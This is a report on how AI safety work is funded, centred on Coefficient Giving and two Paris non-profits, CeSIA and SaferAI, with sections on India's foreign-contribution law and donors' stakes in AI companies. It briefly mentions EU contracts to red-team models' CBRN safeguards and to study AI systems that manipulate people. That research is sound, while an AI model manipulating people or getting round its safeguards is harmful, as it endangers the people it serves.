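The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, an American organisation known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and starting organisations). It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

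Outside estimates for 2025 run to about $400 million because they count a wider selection of its public grants. No other funder comes close.

| Funder | Where its money comes from | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
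| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss non-profit that also invests | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |

Most of these figures, apart from Coefficient's own totals, are rough estimates, and some money may be counted twice because funders also give through one another. By this count, Coefficient supplied about 70% of the total in 2025 and will supply a little under 60% in 2026.

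The real share is probably lower, since the table leaves out smaller donors and general foundations. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropists gave some $9–15 billion to climate work in 2023, about 20 times as much as they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety, of which $168 million would be 22–37%. But the $168 million may not include Coefficient's grants for AI policy, so this share could be too low. Either way, one donor couple provides a very large part of the money, and Coefficient itself calls its share "concentrated".

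The share of this funding that leaves the United States and Britain is harder to establish, because Coefficient does not split its totals by country. Sorting its public grants by where each recipient is based could mislead, since a Californian training programme may use its grant to support a student from Nairobi, and a "global" organisation may spend its whole grant in Washington. Nearly all the successes Coefficient listed in 2025 are American or British, including work at Stanford and Georgetown universities and courses run by BlueDot Impact in London.

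CeSIA planned to spend $338,000 in its first year, so 1% of Coefficient's expected giving in 2026 would pay for about 30 centres of that size abroad for a year.

### How a grant reaches a small group

The simplest route is a direct grant. A staff member at the foundation investigates a group and recommends a sum, and colleagues approve it. Coefficient has simplified this process, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation.

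Small foreign groups probably benefit less from this speed than one might think. Coefficient says that staff time, rather than money, is now the main limit on its giving. Checking a four-person group in an unfamiliar country can take nearly as long as checking a large one in Berkeley, for a far smaller grant. Coefficient has also moved towards bigger grants, and recently approved $160 million, more than 470 times CeSIA's first-year budget, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

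Twelve people recommended grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, based on their estimates of how much good additional money would do at each organisation. Tallinn was the only funder and was due to give $34.92 million, according to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The fund also published suggestions for other donors, which could help a group that narrowly missed getting a grant.

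In regranting, a donor gives a budget to someone who knows the field and lets that person spend it. The regrantor can risk a small, early grant on a group that a foundation would not have time to investigate. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* makes a related case for taking applications from anyone, because organisations that receive large grants today needed small ones to get started.

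A new group without a legal entity or a bank account can use a fiscal sponsor, an existing organisation that receives the money and runs the project under its own name. Sponsors also save foreign donors some paperwork. An American private foundation that gives abroad must usually either establish that the recipient is equivalent to an American charity or monitor how it spends the grant. If a sponsor has already satisfied the foundation, the next project can be much easier to fund.

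Finally, much of the money pays for training. Donors fund courses, stipends or fellowships, as they do for the ILINA Program's junior researchers in Nairobi, and some graduates then start their own groups. Both French groups have roots in an organisation that ran such courses.

### CeSIA and its host

EffiSciences, a French association that trained students to work on risks from technology, set up CeSIA in Paris in May 2024. Its executive director, Florent Berthet, had earlier co-founded the French branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who had coordinated most of EffiSciences' work on AI, became CeSIA's director. Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on what AI safety institutes do, was its first head of research.

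At first CeSIA was not a separate legal entity, though its founders planned to register it as its own non-profit later. Berthet told a would-be donor on Manifund to give to EffiSciences, which would credit the money to CeSIA if it recognised the donor's name. Otherwise the donor could email him the amount and date of the donation.

The appeal on the same website set out the first year's budget:

- $212,000 for salaries, covering the equivalent of six full-time jobs;
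- $74,000 for programmes, mostly research grants and internships;
- $52,000 for offices, travel, computing and other general costs.

Salaries came to about $35,000 per full-time job. CeSIA had already raised $150,000, or 44% of the budget, and counted on more than 15 volunteers. The appeal did not name the donors who had given the $150,000, and it did not work especially well for finding new ones. The donor whom Berthet redirected had been unable to give through the project and complained about its high minimum, short deadline and low visibility.

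Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, asked in the comments why such a small organisation wanted to do advocacy, research and training at once. Berthet replied that the activities supported each other, because the courses brought in volunteers and technical tools gave CeSIA a reason to talk to public institutions. He conceded that CeSIA might have to drop some of these activities.

CeSIA's scope hasn't narrowed much since. Segerie (2026), the director's CV, describes a team of seven working on French policy, the EU's AI rules and international agreements. Segerie has also taught AI safety since 2022 at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, two of France's most selective institutions. *Announcing CeSIA* described these courses as the first and only accredited ones on the subject in France. They are CeSIA's most solid domestic result, because a university has to give up teaching time and award credits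 for them. They could also survive the loss of a foreign donor more easily than a campaign.

CeSIA has good access to politicians for an organisation of its age. Ségerie has presented twice at the French Senate, once in front of the minister for AI. CeSIA also worked with the Paris Peace Forum, an established French organisation, to consult research funders in connection with France's G7 presidency. They used a questionnaire to ask foundations and public bodies what they were funding, in order to find gaps and overlaps.

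The white paper that followed (Paris Peace Forum, 2026) estimates that philanthropists spend about one dollar on AI safety and security research for every $400 invested in making AI more capable. It describes poor allocation of money as a bigger problem than a shortage. Research teams use different benchmarks, computing resources and access to models, so nobody can compare their findings. The paper proposes a joint research roadmap to guide public and philanthropic funding. This gives CeSIA some say in how funders set priorities, which is unusual for a group that might apply to the same funders.

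CeSIA has tried to show that the French public is on its side as well. In a poll it commissioned from OpinionWay, 8% of respondents wanted to speed up AI development and 42% wanted to pause it or slow it significantly, according to the recruitment post *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*. CeSIA had an obvious interest in the result, and agreeing with a pollster takes no effort. Still, the poll makes it harder to claim that concern about AI in France exists only because foreigners fund it.

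### SaferAI and its clients

Siméon Campos, another co-founder of EffiSciences, started SaferAI in 2023. The Paris-based non-profit studies how AI companies manage risk, rates them on it and helps write technical standards. Campos at first ran it without a salary and lived on other grants. He now sits on the board (OECD's *Siméon Campos*), and Henry Papadatos is managing director (OECD's *Henry Papadatos*).

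SaferAI's staff have less conventional backgrounds for AI safety than CeSIA's founders. Its Manifund page listed a head of research from the consultancy Gartner, a head of policy who had worked at the OECD, and a head of standards from aviation. Its adviser Cornelia Kutterer used to run European government affairs at Microsoft. People with these backgrounds may be more useful in Brussels than another machine-learning researcher would be, because much of the debate there is about procedures and standards.

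The same page shows how regranting works. Adam Gleave, who runs the Californian research organisation FAR.AI, had about $125,000 left to distribute and gave most of it to SaferAI. That was roughly a quarter of his whole budget. He liked SaferAI's contacts and progress, but worried that inexperienced managers were trying to do ratings, standards and policy advice at once. Nanda had made much the same complaint about CeSIA.

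Gleave declared that he had no significant relationship with the SaferAI team. FAR.AI and SaferAI have since become partners. In February 2026, they and the American group SecureBio won a contract to help the EU's AI Office assess whether models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Over three years they will build risk scenarios, design tests and try to break models' safeguards, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The sequence shows how few people are available to fund, judge and do this work, though nothing about it is improper.

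CeSIA is part of a second consortium under the same tender, with Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp. The consortium will work until 2028 on AI systems that manipulate people. FAR.AI is a subcontractor in this consortium, and EquiStamp is a subcontractor on the weapons contract, so the two teams overlap.

SaferAI's British contract is smaller. In October 2025 DSIT paid the French non-profit, then two years old, £63,542.92 to review the risk assessment methods of UK AISI, the DSIT institute that many other countries were trying to copy. According to DSIT's *Justification* (2025), officials did not hold a competition because they thought that, for technical reasons, no other supplier could do the work.

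| | CeSIA | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | May 2024, inside EffiSciences | 2023, by a co-founder of EffiSciences |
| People | Seven staff in 2026 | Managing director and specialists in risk, policy and standards |
| Known donors | $150,000 raised by the time of its first appeal, donors not named | A regrant of up to $125,000; other donors not listed in public |
| Public clients | EU AI Office | EU AI Office, British government |
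| Clearest use at home | Accredited university courses; presentations at the Senate | Work on the EU's code of practice for large models |

CeSIA is better known than SaferAI among French students and politicians. SaferAI's most obvious users are in Brussels and London, though its work on the EU's code and tests will also affect France.

### How much of the income is foreign

The published figures allow only a rough comparison of CeSIA's staff costs with its income from an EU contract. Its 2024 budget was about $56,000 per full-time job, including overheads, so seven people would cost roughly $394,000 a year. The EU tender is worth about €9 million for six subjects, an average of €1.5 million per contract, or €500,000 a year over three years. If the four partners on CeSIA's contract share it equally, CeSIA gets €125,000 a year, or around $145,000.

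$145,000 ÷ $394,000 = 37%

If EU money counts as domestic, foreign donors could be paying for up to 63% of CeSIA's work. That maximum would be higher if pay has risen since 2024 or if CeSIA's part of the contract is smaller than a quarter. It would be lower if French donors provide much of the rest. CeSIA's training programme, ML4Good, has also received money from the European Commission.

The only two payments to SaferAI with a published amount or upper limit are the British contract, worth about $85,000, and Gleave's regrant of up to $125,000. Both came from outside France and the EU. Together they total at most about $210,000, but they are a poor guide to the foreign share of SaferAI's whole budget because they leave out the EU contract and the undisclosed donors.

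The regrant depended on one person liking SaferAI's plans, whereas the British government bought a service it needed. That sale is the most encouraging part of SaferAI's record, because any competent group could in principle sell the same service to its own government. Counting both payments as "foreign dependence" would obscure this difference.

### What Indian law would do to a group like this

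France lets an ordinary association accept private donations from abroad without asking permission first, but India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act of 2010 requires a non-profit to register with the home ministry or get its approval before accepting foreign money. Parliament made the Act considerably stricter in 2020.

An Indian group like CeSIA would need to register before it could freely accept grants from a funder in California. To qualify, it would need to have existed for three years and spent at least ₹15 lakh (₹1.5 million, or less than $20,000) on its main activities. Most new AI safety groups would fail the first condition. They could instead ask for prior permission, which covers a particular sum from a particular donor for a stated purpose. The ministry would still have to agree, so it would make little difference if the funder approved the grant within twelve days of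 the first conversation.

The graduates could not easily use another group's registration either. Since 2020, Indian law has barred organisations from passing foreign contributions on to other organisations, even registered ones, so a local intermediary could not legally collect foreign donations and regrant them to small groups. A registered charity could run the project as part of its own work, as EffiSciences did with CeSIA, but it could not hand over the foreign money once the project became independent.

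An Indian group must receive foreign money in a designated account at the State Bank of India's main branch in New Delhi, and it may spend no more than 20% of that money on administration. The definition of administration excludes some research and training staff but includes rent and the people who manage an organisation. General expenses were 15% of CeSIA's first budget. An executive director and a head of operations on average pay would have brought the total to about 36%. An Indian group with the same budget would have needed domestic money to pay for part of its management.

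The Act also bars foreign contributions to candidates, parties, legislators and organisations that produce news or current affairs. In January 2024 the home ministry cancelled the registration of the Centre for Policy Research, one of Delhi's leading think tanks. The centre said the ministry had treated policy reports on its website as current-affairs programming. An AI safety group that publishes reports and briefs legislators would have reason to worry about that precedent.

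Commercial work is easier to fund from abroad because Indian law does not count a fee for services in the ordinary course of business as a foreign contribution. An Indian company could therefore probably have sold UK AISI the review that SaferAI wrote. Donors can also pay for individual Indians to study or work abroad. The law may therefore push AI safety work towards companies and emigration, neither of which gives India an independent group that a parliamentary committee could call to give evidence.

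India has understandable reasons to regulate foreign money in politics, although domestic donors can have agendas too. Few Indian philanthropists are known to fund work on extreme AI risks, so a law that mainly restricts foreign donors leaves little money for this work. China's restrictions on foreign charities have a similar effect on groups such as Concordia AI.

### One donor's priorities

Coefficient has itself given reasons not to rely on it. In 2025 it wrote that money is less interchangeable in policy work than in other fields, because a group's donors affect how others see it. A group that works on European policy, for example, benefits from having "identifiably European funders". Coefficient also admitted that it had been slow to see the growing value of technical safety research and was having to catch up, a mistake that can leave a whole field short of money when one donor dominates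 it.

Many of Good Ventures' main grantees want no single donor to provide more than half of their income. A group that keeps to this rule and has $200,000 from other donors can take up to $200,000 from Good Ventures. Each extra dollar it raised locally, from a donor in France for example, would let it accept another dollar from Good Ventures.

Coefficient Giving is trying to bring in other donors and advises more than 20 wealthy individuals who give to AI safety. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), it directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all causes, including global health and farm animals. More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, over twice the previous year's amount. Good Ventures still provided roughly four-fifths of the total.

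Coefficient has also become more active in starting organisations. When it thinks one is missing, it says "we consider it part of our jobs to help create it." This may be an efficient way to fill research gaps, but if an American funder picks the gap and finds the founder in a country with a small AI safety community, it has already chosen much of the group's agenda. CeSIA has a stronger claim to being a local organisation because Ségerie was teaching in Paris two years before it existed.

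European groups do have some alternatives. In 2025 the European AI & Society Fund supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries with money from 17 funding partners (*Annual report 2025*). More than half of the organisations work on social or environmental justice. A group that studies deepfakes or discrimination may find funding there, but one that studies loss of control will probably still have to approach Coefficient.

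### Donors with shares in AI companies

Five of the six funders in the table, or their main donors, have invested in Anthropic or OpenAI, the two companies that safety groups most need to examine. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic Ventures also took part. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI.

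AI companies also give directly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropies in supporting the AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million for research and independent tests, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Employees and founders will probably give more, since Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Coefficient is already planning for a possible surge in donations. The field could then depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna and more on the value of AI companies.

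Donors can influence grantees without threatening them. Donors who like Anthropic may prefer groups whose work helps the company test its models, and overlook groups that want to restrict it. A small organisation can notice this pattern and choose its projects accordingly.

The policies these groups and their funders have supported so far are hardly those of an industry front. Tallinn backs ControlAI, which wants to ban the superintelligence that the leading companies are trying to build, and his stated grant priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. CeSIA wants to replace companies' voluntary promises with binding rules and to have evaluations that don't depend on the companies' goodwill. But donors are not equally generous to every kind of critic, and PauseAI received less than $600,000 in its first three years.

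SaferAI has the more awkward problem because it rates AI companies. It told Manifund that it could not publish a detailed list of its funders "for various reasons", but said they come from "the wider AI safety space". CeSIA notes in its recruitment post that before the financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took money from the firms whose products they graded. Nothing suggests that an AI company pays SaferAI for its ratings, but readers of its Anthropic rating can't check whether SaferAI's donors own shares in Anthropic.

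Disclosing funders is easy. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, names supporters on its website and refuses primary funding from governments and companies (CFG's *Our funding*). Some donors may have good reasons for wanting privacy, particularly in countries where the government punishes recipients, but this justification is weaker for groups in Paris. A group that grades how well others manage risk should be able to name the funders of that work.

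### Where the trained researchers go

ML4Good, which Ségerie founded in 2022, runs short courses on AI safety. Others have repeated them more than 20 times in Europe, Latin America and elsewhere. Ségerie claims that hundreds of people have moved into AI safety careers through ML4Good and CeSIA. In 2024, CeSIA's founders claimed they had steered more than 30 people towards such careers. Both figures are self-reported and may be based on different definitions, so the increase is hard to interpret.

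Their former students' employers include the EU AI Office; Mistral, the leading French developer; LawZero in Montreal; and MATS, a Californian programme that trains safety researchers. Without knowing how many work at each, one can't tell whether France has gained or lost, but it has kept some of them in jobs where they can affect European rules or French models.

The pull from abroad will probably get stronger. Coefficient encourages its best grantees to spend more on computing and on higher salaries to compete for talent, and it recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research in Berkeley. This makes sense if the aim is to get the most research done quickly. But the donor who pays for a course in Paris or Cape Town may also be helping an organisation in California hire the course's best graduates, not many of whom would stay for CeSIA's original $35,000 a head.

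People who leave to work abroad can come back, or be useful from where they are. Variengien worked at Redwood and wrote his master's thesis at Conjecture, a London company, before he became CeSIA's head of research. A student from a country with no AI safety jobs may have no job to return to, and keeping her at home would not create one. For most people, a job at UK AISI is a good outcome.

Losing staff to jobs abroad matters more to a new group, which may have only two or three people with the right skills. If one of them leaves for London, the group can lose its link to a ministry as well as a researcher. Donors could reduce the damage by funding several years of salary at home instead of a short fellowship that ends just as the fellow becomes employable abroad. The EU contracts also help, since they give CeSIA and SaferAI specialist work to offer until at least 2028.

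CeSIA is also open to candidates from outside France. In May 2026 it advertised three jobs that did not require French and could be done in Paris or remotely from the EU or Britain. This gives it a much larger pool of candidates for international work, but it will still need French speakers to follow debates in the Senate.
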